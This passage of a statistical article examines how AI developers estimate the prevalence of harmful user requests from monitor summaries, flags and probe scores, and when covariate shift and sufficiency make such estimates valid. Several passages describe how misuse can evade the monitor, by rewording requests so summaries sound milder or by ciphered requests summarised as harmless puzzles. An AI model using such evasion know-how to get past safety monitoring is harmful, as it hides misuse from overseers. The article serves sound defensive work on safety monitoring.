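| Activation probe: training and testing | The conversation up to the labelled passage | Language model |

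The first row mixes the two kinds of label. Anthropic's reviewers started with the report on a user and opened the original requests only if they agreed that it suggested a violation. This is an efficient way to find abusers, but any abuse missing from the report would be recorded as harmless. Epidemiologists call the resulting error verification bias. If reviewers opened only the 10,000 flagged requests in the example, they would find the 1,700 harmful ones but miss the 300 harmful requests among the rest. The true-positive rate would appear to be 100% instead of 85%, and ACC would return 1.7% instead of 2%.

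The labels for the activation probe have a different gap. A language model answers a series of policy questions about each passage, and if its uncertainty could lead to different verdicts, the passage gets no label. Alfano and colleagues exclude these passages when they measure the probe's accuracy, but the probe still scores such passages in live traffic. Excluding them could have a large effect on a prevalence estimate. If a developer left the 9,000 ambiguous requests out of the validation set above, the measured true-positive rate would be 73% and the false-positive rate 0.2%. The monitor would still flag 10% of live traffic, including the ambiguous requests, and ACC would estimate prevalence at 13.5%.

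Labels can still be wrong when the reader sees the full text, especially if that reader is a language model. Tamkin and colleagues treat their concern scores as correct when they look for classifier mistakes. They had checked the scores against human ratings of 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. This supports using the scores to compare clusters, but it does not show that any particular score marks the boundary of harm. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after a model's release, which makes their forecasts comparable with the later measurements. But if the graders miss a kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the measurement will both be too low and may still agree.

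### Why an accurate summary may not be enough

Developers check their summaries. Anthropic's staff compared summaries of computer-use interactions with the originals and rated them on a four-point scale. Counting summaries with at most minor deficiencies, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm. For Clio, reviewers found 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. OpenAI reports more than 4,000 evaluations of its safety summaries, with average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Those scores mainly reflect what a summary includes, so they are weak evidence about what it leaves out.

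These results are good for a tool that helps reviewers decide what to read, but less reassuring for estimating something rare. If 2% of the summaries in the example were incomplete, there would be 2,000 incomplete summaries, as many as there are harmful requests. For a category as rare as those in OpenAI's October 2025 figures, incomplete summaries would far outnumber the cases. An average rating does not show whether the incomplete summaries are spread evenly over the traffic or include a large share of the harmful requests.

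Even if every summary passed the check, the summaries could still omit information that a prevalence estimate needs. Raters compare one summary with one request and judge whether anything important is missing. The estimate, however, depends on what fraction of all the requests with the same summary are harmful. A detail that seems unimportant in a single request can still be informative about the group.

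Of the 9,000 ambiguous requests, 10% are harmful. Suppose half of the 9,000 are numbered like questions copied from a school worksheet, and only 2% of those are harmful, compared with 18% of the others. The summary "the user asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix" is accurate for both groups, and few raters would call it incomplete for omitting a question number. But the omission hides the difference in harm rates, and a summary is safe for estimating prevalence only if the details it drops make no difference to the probability of harm. A developer who sees only the summary must use 10% for every one of these requests and cannot tell when one group starts to grow faster than the other.

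## Why can covariate shift hold for full requests and fail for summaries?

The probability that a request is harmful given its summary is an average of the probabilities for all the full requests that share that summary, weighted by how common each request is. If the mix of requests changes, this average can change even if the probability for each full request stays the same. Covariate shift can therefore hold for full requests and fail for their summaries.

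### A month with more explicit requests

Suppose in every 100,000 live requests, the explicit ones rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the ambiguous ones fall from 9,000 to 7,000, and the ordinary ones stay at 90,000. An explicit request still has an 80% chance of being harmful, because requests from novelists and poisoners have both tripled. The chance of harm also stays the same for ambiguous and ordinary requests, so this is covariate shift for full requests.

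| Kind of request | Posterior | Monitor's summary | Validation set | Harmful | Live traffic | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.80 | flagged | 1,000 | 800 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Ambiguous | 0.10 | flagged | 9,000 | 900 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Ordinary | 1 in 300 | not flagged | 90,000 | 300 | 90,000 | 300 |
| All | | | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 3,400 |

The true prevalence is now 3.4%. PCC on full requests gets this right, since 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/300 = 0.034. But the monitor still flags 10% of requests, so PCC on the flag gives 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 1/300, or 2.0%, the same as before. Harmful requests have risen by 70% and the estimate has not moved. (ACC also gives 2.0%, because it too depends only on the flagged share.)

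The error comes from using 0.17 as the probability that a flagged request is harmful. Of the 10,000 flagged live requests, 3,100 are harmful, so that probability is now 0.31. It rose because the flag covers both explicit and ambiguous requests, and the explicit share of flagged requests has risen from 10% to 30%. The probability that an unflagged request is harmful is still 1 in 300, because all unflagged requests are of one kind.

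Collecting more flags would not help, because the live flags look exactly like the validation flags. The prevalence would be 1.3% if the flagged requests were all ambiguous and 8.3% if they were all explicit, but PCC on the flag would give 2.0% in both cases.

### Why averaging does not preserve the posterior

The full posteriors can be the same in the validation data and the live traffic while the posteriors given a summary differ. By the *tower property* of conditional expectation, the posterior given a summary is the average of the full posteriors over all requests with that summary. In the 2022 paper on covariate shift, Tasche mentions the guess that matching full posteriors must therefore have matching averages, and disproves it with a counterexample.

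The tower property applies within one body of traffic and uses the mix of requests in that traffic. For flagged requests it gives:

validation data: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

live traffic: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

Both calculations are correct. They use the same posteriors, 0.80 and 0.10, with different shares, and covariate shift allows the shares to change.

The tower property guarantees that PCC on summaries is right for the validation set, which is why full requests and flags both gave 2% in section 1. This makes the problem easy to miss. A developer could learn the posteriors on a random half of the labelled requests and find that about 17% of the flagged requests in the other half are harmful, as predicted. Any summary would pass this check, however little it retained, because both halves have the same mix of requests.

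### A formula for the error

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Write w for the importance weight of a request (how much more common it is in live traffic than in the validation data), η for its full posterior, and T for the reduced input, such as a summary or a flag. E stands for an average over the validation data. Under covariate shift for full requests, weighting the validation data by w gives the right answer:

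true prevalence = E[w × η]

PCC on T uses the average posterior of all validation requests with the same T in place of each request's own posterior. Since that average is the same for all of them, only their average weight matters:

PCC estimate on T = E[E(w given T) × E(η given T)]

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

true prevalence − PCC estimate on T = E[covariance of w and η given T]

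The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here it is positive if riskier requests have grown in frequency faster than other requests with the same summary. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) derives the same expression for a related problem, estimating how often a classifier's shortlist of answers omits the correct one.

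In the example, explicit requests have a weight of 3 and ambiguous ones a weight of 7/9. Among flagged validation requests, the average weight is 1, the average posterior is 0.17 and the average of their product is 0.31, so the covariance is 0.31 − 1 × 0.17 = 0.14. Unflagged requests are all of one kind, so their covariance is zero. Flagged requests make up 10% of the validation data, so the error is 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014, which is the gap of 1.4 percentage points between 3.4% and 2.0%.

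Tasche's 2023 paper on invariance assumptions shows that the live posterior for each summary is E(w × η given T) divided by E(w given T), which is 0.31 / 1 for the flag. It equals the validation posterior exactly when the covariance for that summary is zero. The covariance can be zero by chance in a particular month, but a summary that is safe for every possible change in the mix must meet a stricter condition, called sufficiency.

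If a summary merges just two kinds of request, the covariance is:

s × (1 − s) × (difference in weights) × (difference in posteriors)

where s is the first kind's share of the validation requests with that summary. For the flag this is 0.10 × 0.90 × 2.22 × 0.70, or 0.14 again. The error is therefore large when a common summary merges requests of very different risk and the traffic then moves towards one of them.

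The estimate can also be too high. When the chemistry tutor in section 2 doubled the number of ambiguous requests, the true prevalence rose from 2% to 2.87%. The monitor then flagged 19% of requests, so PCC on the flag gives 0.19 × 0.17 + 0.81 × 1/300, or 3.5%. It overestimates because the additional flagged requests all belong to the less risky of the two kinds. Product launches may often have this effect, whereas abusers who learn to word their requests so that the summaries sound milder would bias the estimate downward.

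### Which omitted details matter?

Survey researchers have a similar problem when some people don't respond. The average answer of those who respond is biased if the chance of responding is correlated with the answer, and researchers try to correct this by weighting respondents by characteristics such as age. *Does weighting for nonresponse increase the variance of survey means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) points out that weighting by a characteristic can reduce the bias only if the characteristic is related to both the chance of responding and the answer.

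A detail missing from a summary causes an error only if it is related to both the risk of harm and the change in traffic. Suppose the summaries omit the language of a request. If French and English requests with the same summary are equally likely to be harmful, French traffic can triple without causing an error. If French requests are much riskier, the omission still causes no error as long as French and English requests with the same summary grow at the same rate.

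An accurate summary can omit a detail that is related to both harmfulness and the change in traffic. One such detail is the worksheet numbering in section 3, where 2% of the numbered ambiguous requests were harmful, compared with 18% of the rest. Suppose the monitor can now distinguish explicit, ambiguous and ordinary requests but still omits the question numbers. During the school holidays, the worksheet questions fall from 4,500 to 2,000 and the other ambiguous requests rise from 4,500 to 7,000. Harmful ambiguous requests therefore rise from 900 to 1,300, raising the true prevalence to 2.4%. PCC on the summaries still gives 2.0%, because the number of summaries of each kind has not changed.

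Summarizing violates covariate shift most severely when the text alone determines the label, which is also when the assumption is most plausible for full requests. Each full request then has a probability of harm of either 1 or 0, so a summary shared by harmful and harmless requests combines probabilities that differ as much as possible. The probability of harm given that summary stays the same only if the numbers of harmful and harmless requests behind it change by the same factor.

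In the month in section 2 when misuse doubled, PCC on full requests would have given the correct 4% if the text of each request had determined its label. PCC on the flag would still have given 2.3%.

More detailed summaries don't always give a better estimate. Meghrazi and Li give a numerical example, restated here in terms of requests. Four kinds of request are equally common in the validation data, and the harmful shares are 40%, 0%, 100% and 20% respectively, so the overall prevalence is 40%. In live traffic, the first kind's share doubles, the second's stays the same, the third's falls by a quarter and the fourth's falls by three quarters. The true prevalence is still 40%.

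If a monitor gave every request the same summary, PCC would return the validation prevalence of 40%, which happens to be right. Now suppose the summaries separate the first two kinds of request from the last two. The validation posteriors are 20% for the first pair and 60% for the second, and the pairs make up 75% and 25% of live traffic, so PCC gives 30%. The summaries reveal the shift towards the safer pair but not the shift towards the riskier kind within each pair. These shifts cancel out in the true prevalence, but PCC accounts only for the first. So if a developer improves its summaries and the estimate changes, the new estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

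### Turning a score into a flag

The examples so far use a few separate kinds of request, but Tasche shows that the same thing happens with a continuous score. In Tasche's example, 30% of the validation cases are positive. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 1.5 for positive cases and 0 for the others. The posterior rises smoothly with the score, from 0.12 at a score of 0 to 0.86 at a score of 2.5.

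The live scores follow a single normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance about 1.47, the same variance as the pooled validation scores. The posterior at each score is the same as in validation, so covariate shift holds for the score, and averaging the posteriors over the live scores gives the true prevalence, about 0.76.

Now suppose the estimator receives only a flag for scores above 0.75, halfway between the two validation means. In the validation data, the posterior is 0.59 with a flag and 0.11 without one. About 92.5% of live cases have a flag, so PCC gives 0.925 × 0.59 + 0.075 × 0.11, or about 0.56, which is 20 percentage points too low.

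Many of the flagged validation cases score only a little above the cut, whereas the live scores are typically much higher. The live posterior given a flag is about 0.81. Tasche plots the estimate against the cut, and the estimate does not reach the true prevalence at any cut. It comes closest at a cut near 1.75, where it is about 0.65.

The shift in this example is large, with the average score rising from 0.45 to 2.5, so the 20-point error is not a prediction for real traffic. The example does show that covariate shift can hold for a score but fail for a flag derived from it.

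Storing the scores would avoid this error, but a score also omits information about the request. If two kinds of request receive the same score but one is more likely to be harmful, a change in their proportions changes the probability that a request with that score is harmful. Meghrazi and Li describe this as a concept shift in the scores that a covariate shift in the inputs can cause.

They tested their method on photographs corrupted by noise, blur, fog and other effects. The method weights labelled clean images so that their scores resemble those of the corrupted images, then estimates how often a classifier's shortlist omits the right answer on the corrupted images. The estimate was too low in 62 of 90 settings, and the errors were largest where the classifier failed much more often on corrupted images than on clean images with similar confidence. For each of two classifiers, this difference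 in failure rates correlated with the relative error across settings, at 0.94 or 0.95. Weighting by the scores could not remove the difference, though some of it may come from changes in the posteriors of the full images, because corrupting an image only approximates covariate shift.

### Dropping part of the input

A monitor may also pass on some parts of a request exactly and leave out others. In another of Tasche's examples, one part of the input contains all the information about the label, and the other is independent of both the label and the first part. Covariate shift holds for the whole input whenever it holds for the informative part. If the monitor drops the informative part, the posterior given what remains equals the prevalence, so covariate shift holds only if the prevalence has not changed.

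Suppose the monitor receives only the last digit of each request's serial number. In the validation set, 2% of the requests with each digit are harmful. In the month with more explicit requests, 3.4% are, but PCC on the digit still gives 2%. It would give 2% for any live traffic, so it would be right only when the live rate was also 2%.

No developer would use such a monitor, but a real one may drop an informative part of the input without anyone noticing. For example, an excerpt may omit the one sentence that makes a long request dangerous. If the remaining input contains some but not all of the information about the risk, PCC will detect only part of a change in prevalence.

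### Representations that a model learns

Machine learning researchers met this problem when adapting classifiers to new data. A common approach is to train a network to turn each input into a *representation*, a list of numbers, so that the representations of labelled and unlabelled inputs have similar distributions. The classifier then uses these representations, and researchers hope that what it learned from the labelled inputs will also apply to the unlabelled ones.

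Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) pointed out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that covariate shift can fail for the representation even if it holds for the input. Their argument concerns inputs that share a representation, and it also applies to requests that share a summary.

They illustrate the danger with points in a square, where a point is positive if it lies in the upper half. The labelled points are all in the upper left and lower right quarters, and the unlabelled ones are all in the upper right and lower left. The representation keeps only the horizontal position. The labelled points are positive on the left and negative on the right, so a classifier can get every one right. This relation is reversed among the unlabelled points, so the same classifier gets every one wrong. Yet the horizontal positions have the same distribution in both sets,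 so comparing the representations would reveal no difference.

The example is more extreme than the case of the 3,000 explicit requests. Its labelled and unlabelled points do not overlap, so nobody could learn the posteriors of the unlabelled points from the labelled ones, even with both coordinates. Half of the points in each set are positive, so PCC on the horizontal position would still give the right prevalence, even though every individual prediction would be wrong. For a safety monitor too, matching distributions of summaries are not evidence of matching posteriors.

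Johansson and colleagues also proved that the error rate of a classifier using such a representation is at most the sum of three terms. A developer can estimate two of them from labelled validation data and unlabelled live data. The third is unobservable and measures how much more the lost information matters for prediction in live data than in validation data. It is zero if the lost information matters equally in both.

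Even so, there are good statistical reasons to reduce the input. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, note that importance weights for full inputs must account for every change in the inputs, even those unrelated to the label. This makes the weights hard to estimate and the results noisier. A shorter representation that keeps everything relevant to the label avoids much of this difficulty and noise. But they warn that a representation learned from data may lose some of that information, and that the probability of the label given the representation may differ between the two sets. Their bound on the resulting error includes terms for both problems.

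Johansson and colleagues concluded that the posteriors given a representation stay the same in general only if the representation is invertible, meaning the full input can be recovered from it. That would rule out every summary, since summaries discard information. Tasche's theorem on sufficiency shows that this requirement is stricter than necessary.

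## When does a summary keep the covariate-shift property?

A summary doesn't have to preserve the whole request, as an invertible representation would. It only has to preserve the probability of harm. A summary is *sufficient* if, in the validation data, every request is as likely to be harmful given its summary as given its full text. With T(x) for the summary of a request x and η(x) for the posterior given the full request, the condition is:

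P_validation(harmful given T(x)) = η(x) for every request x

(The equation may fail for a set of requests that has probability zero.) Tasche proved in 2022 that this is exactly what a summary needs. Suppose that covariate shift holds for full requests. Theorem 1 of that paper states that it then also holds for the summaries, whatever the live traffic, if and only if the summary is sufficient. The only restriction is that the live traffic must contain no requests that have probability zero in the validation data. In symbols, let C(X) be the set of all such bodies of live traffic in which the posteriors given the full request match the validation data, and let C(T) be the set in which the posteriors given the summary match. Then:

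T is sufficient if and only if C(X) is contained in C(T)

The monitor's flag fails the sufficiency condition, because an explicit request has a 0.80 probability of being harmful, while a flagged request has a probability of 0.17. A summary with the three values "explicit", "ambiguous" and "ordinary" would meet the condition if all requests of the same kind were equally likely to be harmful. It would do so even though nobody could reconstruct a request from it. Sufficiency concerns only the validation data, so a developer could in principle determine whether a summary is sufficient before any live traffic arrives.

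Equivalently, among requests with the same summary, the harmful and harmless ones must have the same distribution of full texts. Someone given the full texts of one harmful and one harmless request that share a sufficient summary could only guess which was which.

### The proof

A sufficient summary keeps the covariate-shift property. By the tower property, the live posterior given a summary is the average of η over the live requests with that summary. If the summary is sufficient, η equals the validation posterior given that summary for all of these requests, so the live posterior equals it too, whatever the mix of requests.

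Conversely, a summary that inherits covariate shift for every permitted body of live traffic must be sufficient. Tasche proves this by building live traffic out of the validation data. The proof takes any set H of full requests that has positive probability in the validation data, such as all requests longer than a page, and uses only the requests in H as the live traffic.

Covariate shift holds for full requests in this traffic, because removing other requests does not change how likely a request in H is to be harmful. By assumption, it then holds for the summaries too, so PCC on the summaries must return the true prevalence in H:

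P_validation(harmful given H) = average of P_validation(harmful given T) over the requests in H

This equation must hold for every choice of H. By definition, the posterior given the full request is the function of the request whose average over every such set equals the harmful share of that set. The posterior given the summary has the same property, and it is also a function of the request because the monitor computes the summary from the request. The two posteriors are therefore equal, which is the definition of sufficiency.

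If the summary is the flag and H is the explicit requests, the equation would require 0.80 to equal 0.17, so it fails. It also fails for traffic much less extreme than a month of only explicit requests, which no developer will ever see. If additional explicit requests make up 1% of live traffic and the other 99% has the same mix as before, the true prevalence is 2.78%, but PCC on the flag gives 2.15%.

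### Scores, tiers and flags

Tasche (2021) points out in *Calibrating sufficiently* that the exact posterior is itself sufficient, so a sufficient summary can be one number per request, however long the request is. No sufficient summary can contain less information than this, because a summary is sufficient only if the posterior can be computed from it.

Any one-to-one function of the posterior, such as its log-odds, is also sufficient. The values don't have to look like probabilities. A monitor that scored explicit requests 9, ambiguous ones 5 and ordinary ones 1 would work as well as one that reported the posterior, because the developer could learn from the validation data how often requests with each score are harmful. A score is sufficient if it ranks every pair of requests in the same order as the posterior does, with ties only where the posteriors are equal.

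Tasche doubts the assumption, made by some machine learning researchers, that most classifiers meet this standard. It is plausible that requests with higher scores are more often harmful on average, but much less plausible that the score puts every pair of full requests in the right order, since the classifier would need to have used all the relevant information in them.

Tiers cut from an exact posterior are sufficient only if the posterior is constant within each tier. Otherwise a tier merges requests of different risk, just as the flag does. Narrower tiers limit the resulting error. The validation and live posteriors given a tier are both averages of the posteriors within it, so they can't differ by more than the range of those posteriors. Ten tiers of equal width would keep the error of PCC below 10 percentage points, but that bound is too loose to help much when the prevalence is 2%.

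The lowest tier matters most, since nearly all requests fall in it. Suppose it covers posteriors from 0 to 0.10 and so merges the ambiguous requests with the ordinary ones. In the month of the chemistry tutor's launch, when ambiguous requests doubled, replacing ordinary ones, PCC on the tiers would estimate 2.0%, while the true figure was 2.87%. A developer who must use tiers should make them much narrower near zero than near one.

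A yes/no flag allows only two posteriors, so it can be sufficient only if the full requests have at most two distinct posteriors. The running example has three, so no flag is sufficient there. Tasche (2022) concludes that no flag is sufficient when the input has a continuous component that is informative about the label. This needs a small qualification, because the posterior could jump from 0.1 to 0.8 at some value of that component and be flat on either side, and a flag that switched at the jump would then be sufficient. If the posterior rises gradually, as in the example with normally distributed scores in section 4, no cutoff gives a sufficient flag.

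A flag may still be enough for the purpose it was built for. Suppose a team reviews every request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. With the full text, the team would pick the explicit and ambiguous requests. The monitor flags exactly those requests, so the team would review the same ones using the flag alone. Another team suspends accounts only when the chance exceeds 50%. It would act on the explicit requests if it had the full text, but it would never act on the flag alone, because no flagged request appears to have more than a 17% chance of being harmful. Tasche's 2021 paper, building on earlier work, shows that a summary is sufficient if and only if the best decisions based on it are as good as the best decisions based on the full input at every threshold between 0 and 1. Good performance at the one threshold a safety team uses is therefore weak evidence of sufficiency.

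### When the text settles the label

If "harmful" means that the text breaks a written policy, η is either 0 or 1 for each request. The posterior given a sufficient summary must then also be 0 or 1, so the summary must determine every request's label without error. A sufficient flag exists, but it is a perfect classifier, and a developer who had one could count the flags. If even two recurring requests share a summary and only one of them violates the policy, the summary is not sufficient.

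If harm depends on intent, the summary has to meet a lower standard. A novelist and a poisoner who type the same sentence can have the same summary, because the full text would not distinguish them either.

But a definition based on intent raises the same problem one level up, because the full request is itself a reduced input that leaves out facts about the person asking. In section 2, the tutor's additional chemistry questions all came from students who meant no harm, and the posterior for an ambiguous request halved. Covariate shift might have held for the text together with facts about the person, but it failed for the text alone because the text was not sufficient for that larger input. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes a chain of this kind, from a score to the features behind it and then to the state of the world. Uncertainty that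 seems irreducible at one level may shrink with the information available at the next.

Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on the category of harm. A summary that records every chemical a user mentions might be sufficient for estimating how common requests about poisons are, but useless for estimating how common requests about fraud are. If a developer rewrites its policy and changes the definition of harm, a summary that was sufficient before may no longer be.

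### Why calibration is not evidence of sufficiency

Developers commonly check that a score is *calibrated*, meaning that 17% of requests with a score of 0.17 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Passing this check doesn't prove that the score can stand in for the full request, because a developer can calibrate any summary by replacing each of its values with the share of validation requests with that value that are harmful. Doing this to the monitor's flag produces a perfectly calibrated score with two values, 0.17 and 1 in 300, but the score is no closer to being sufficient than the flag was.

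Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example. In it, two kinds of case are equally common, one with a 90% chance of being positive and the other with a 10% chance. A score of 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the two kinds. If the riskier kind grew to three quarters of live cases, the true prevalence would be 70%, but PCC on this score would still estimate 50%.

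The difference between calibration and sufficiency shows up clearly in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible error

The calibration error measures how far the score is from the posterior given that score. The *grouping loss* is the average variance of the full posterior among requests with the same score, and it is zero exactly when the score is sufficient. The irreducible error would remain even with the full request. For the calibrated flag in the running example, the calibration error is zero, the grouping loss is 0.0044 and the irreducible error is 0.0127. About a quarter of the total error comes from merging explicit and ambiguous requests, which no calibration check would detect.

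Recalibrating does not reduce the grouping loss, because it changes only the number attached to each score and leaves the same requests grouped together. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that a developer has to change the score so that it retains more information.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) found that neural networks for images and text could have large differences in risk among cases with the same score, even when the networks were calibrated or had been recalibrated. Grouping loss, which measures these differences, was larger than the calibration error for one image classifier, ConvNeXt. Grouping loss is hard to estimate because it depends on the true posteriors, which nobody observes. The paper's method gives a lower bound, so it can show that a score is far from sufficient but not that it is sufficient.

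### Summaries that are nearly sufficient

Few real summaries will be exactly sufficient, so it matters how much a small shortfall costs. The covariance formula in section 4 implies a limit:

error of PCC on T ≤ √(grouping loss) × √(average variance of the importance weights within a summary)

In the month when explicit requests tripled, the two factors for the flag were 0.066 and 0.21. Their product, 0.014, equals the actual error of 1.4 percentage points, so the error can reach the limit.

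A grouping loss that looks negligible can still be too large for a rare category. Suppose that 0.05% of requests belong to the category, the grouping loss is only 0.0001, and the second factor is 0.2. The error can then be as large as 0.2 percentage points, which is four times the prevalence. This would happen if one request in 10,000 were harmful but had the same summary as harmless requests, and such harmful requests became 21 times as common.

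Some researchers accept a summary that falls slightly short of sufficiency in exchange for less random error. *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction* (Stojanov et al., 2019) proposes finding a short representation that keeps the features relevant to the label, then computing the importance weights from it. Tasche's 2023 paper on invariance assumptions describes this method as a way to find an approximately sufficient reduction.

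A lower-dimensional representation can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Jiao and colleagues derived an upper bound on the additional error of a classifier trained with such weights, and the bound falls more slowly with sample size when there are more dimensions. For a function of moderate smoothness (an index of 2 in their notation), halving the bound takes about 8 times as much data with a two-dimensional representation and about 4,000 times as much with a twenty-dimensional input. These figures apply to labelling individual cases and assume that the representation is sufficient. If it is not, more data of the same kind does not remove the error caused by the lost information.

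In *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, Wang and Rudin (2017) tested reductions to very few dimensions on simulated and real data. The reductions helped only sometimes, because they introduced bias. For a developer with millions of live requests, random error is often a smaller problem than bias, so the case for accepting this added bias is weaker.

### When an insufficient summary works anyway

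Theorem 1 concerns every possible change in the mix of requests. For one particular month, as section 4 showed, it is enough that the importance weight w and the posterior have zero covariance among requests with the same summary. Tasche's 2023 paper writes this condition with the label in place of the posterior:

E(w × label given T) = E(w given T) × P(harmful given T)

where the label is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The paper describes this as independence: among requests with the same summary, the weight must be unrelated to the label.

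Suppose that 100,000 live requests consist of 2,000 explicit, 18,000 ambiguous and 80,000 ordinary ones, with the same posteriors as before. The true prevalence is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 1/300, or 3.67%. The monitor flags 20% of requests, so PCC on the flag gives 0.20 × 0.17 + 0.80 × 1/300, which is also 3.67%. The flag is still insufficient, but the estimate is correct because explicit and ambiguous requests have both doubled, so explicit ones still make up 10% of flagged requests and the posterior given a flag is still 0.17. A news story about a poisoning might have this effect if it prompted all kinds of people to ask about dangerous chemicals.

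As in section 4, the developer could not tell from the flags alone whether the mix within them had changed.

The equation holds under a slightly weaker condition than independence, which is that harmful and harmless requests with the same summary have the same average weight. In the worksheet example from section 3, 2% of the numbered ambiguous questions and 18% of the other ambiguous requests are harmful. If the numbered questions rise from 4,500 to 4,800, the other ambiguous requests double to 9,000 and the explicit ones stay at 1,000, then 2,516 of 14,800 flagged requests are harmful. That is 17% again, even though the mix within the flag has changed. This match is a coincidence, and there is no reason to expect it the following month.

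A better reason to trust the condition is that the change in traffic depends only on the summary. All requests with the same summary then have the same weight, so it doesn't matter how much their risks differ. A developer can arrange this when it chooses which requests to label. Suppose it labels 5,000 randomly chosen flagged requests and 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones from a month's traffic. Half the sample is flagged, compared with 10% of the traffic. But the sample is random within each group, so the posteriors given a flag and given no flag match those in the traffic, apart from sampling error. PCC on the flag gives the correct rate, 2%.

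Hein states the general rule in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that, for cases with the same input, selection must not depend on the label. In PCC on summaries, the input is the summary. Choosing requests by something in the full text that the summary omits can therefore cause an error even when users have not changed. If the developer labels every explicit request but only one in ten of the others, 890 of the 1,900 flagged requests in the sample are harmful, or 47%. PCC on the flag would then give 5.0% instead of 2%, even when applied to the traffic the sample came from.

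Tasche accepts that the theorem may not matter when the sampling guarantees covariate shift for the summary. But that guarantee covers only the traffic the developer sampled. If the developer uses the same posteriors the next month, it again needs either a sufficient summary or a change in traffic that happens to keep covariate shift for the summary.

### Requests that the validation data lack

The theorem excludes live requests that could not have occurred in the validation data. PCC has no posterior for these requests. If live traffic consists entirely of them, covariate shift formally holds because there are no validation posteriors to contradict, but Hein concludes that useful predictions about them are impossible without further assumptions.

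Summaries add to the difficulty by making new requests look familiar. Suppose that 1,000 live requests are in a cipher absent from the validation data, and 900 of them are harmful. If the monitor summarises them all as ordinary requests for help with a puzzle, PCC on the summaries would count about 3 as harmful. A developer with the full requests would not know their posterior probability of harm either, but could at least see that they matched nothing in the validation data.

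Tasche argues that the theorem can still serve as a test for a "fatal flaw", even though it excludes the unfamiliar inputs that often lead researchers to adapt a classifier. A representation that fails even when every live input is familiar is a poor candidate for the harder case where some are unfamiliar.

Jiao and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the representation. They assume that it is sufficient in both the labelled and the new data, and that the probability of the label given the representation is the same in both. Covariate shift for the full input then follows from covariate shift for the representation, which reverses the direction of Tasche's theorem. For a safety monitor, this would mean assuming that a new kind of request is just as likely to be harmful as old requests with the same summary. People trying to evade the monitor have a strong incentive to violate this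 assumption.

### Sufficient summaries when the posteriors drift

A sufficient summary inherits covariate shift, so it is no help if covariate shift fails for the full requests. Something weaker may survive. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, defined *covariate shift with posterior drift*, in which the posteriors may change as long as their order does not:

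validation posterior = f(live posterior), for some strictly increasing function f

*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) illustrates the idea with two patients. If one patient, perhaps a smoker, is more likely than the other to have a disease according to the data from one population, that patient must also be more likely to have it in the second population. Ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which f changes nothing. Prior probability shift is another special case, because it multiplies every request's odds of being harmful by the same factor, which preserves their order.

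Tasche proved that a sufficient summary also keeps this weaker property, with the same function f. In the month when misuse doubled to 4%, PCC gave 2.7% on full requests and would have given the same on any sufficient summary. Both estimates are too low because the developer doesn't know f and so cannot convert the validation posteriors into the live ones.

The order is still useful for choosing what to review. Scott showed that a team that can read only a fixed share of the live traffic will find as many harmful requests as possible by reading those with the highest validation posteriors, even after the posteriors have drifted. A monitor with a sufficient score could therefore keep sending reviewers the requests most likely to be harmful, even if PCC on the same score underestimated the prevalence by a third.

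## Does adjusted classify-and-count stay valid on summaries?

ACC stays valid on summaries if live traffic differs from the validation data by prior probability shift. The summaries can be very crude, as long as they carry some information about harm. ACC generally fails under covariate shift, even when covariate shift also holds for the summaries and PCC on them is correct.

### Why summaries inherit prior probability shift

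Under prior probability shift, each full text makes up the same share of harmful requests in live traffic as in the validation data. Write T(x) for the summary of a request x. Then for any summary t:

P_live(T(x) = t given harmful) = P_validation(T(x) = t given harmful)

Each side adds up the shares of all the texts that are summarized as t, and none of those shares has changed. The monitor therefore still flagged 85% of harmful requests in the month when misuse doubled. The same argument applies to harmless requests.

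The posterior given a summary lacks this stability, as section 4 showed, so Tasche (2022) calls prior probability shift robust and covariate shift fragile. The result does not require a sufficiency condition. It holds for flags, tiers, excerpts, and summaries that a language model words slightly differently each time, provided the developer does not change the model or its instructions.

ACC requires less than prior probability shift, because it reuses only the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose half of the people who sent explicit harmful requests learn to word them ambiguously. Of every 2,000 harmful requests, 400 are now explicit, 1,300 ambiguous and 300 ordinary. Prior probability shift fails for the full requests, but the monitor still flags 1,700 of the 2,000, so ACC is still correct if the false-positive rate has not changed either. *Estimating prevalence with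 precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) uses this weaker condition, under which only the classifier's output must keep the same distribution within each class. If prior probability shift holds for the full requests, it also holds for the reduced input, and it sometimes holds for the reduced input even when it fails for the full requests.

### The cost in precision

A cruder summary makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, worked out the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator can have when the developer knows exactly what each class looks like. In terms of the R² from section 2, now computed for live traffic, it is:

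variance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (number of live requests × R²)

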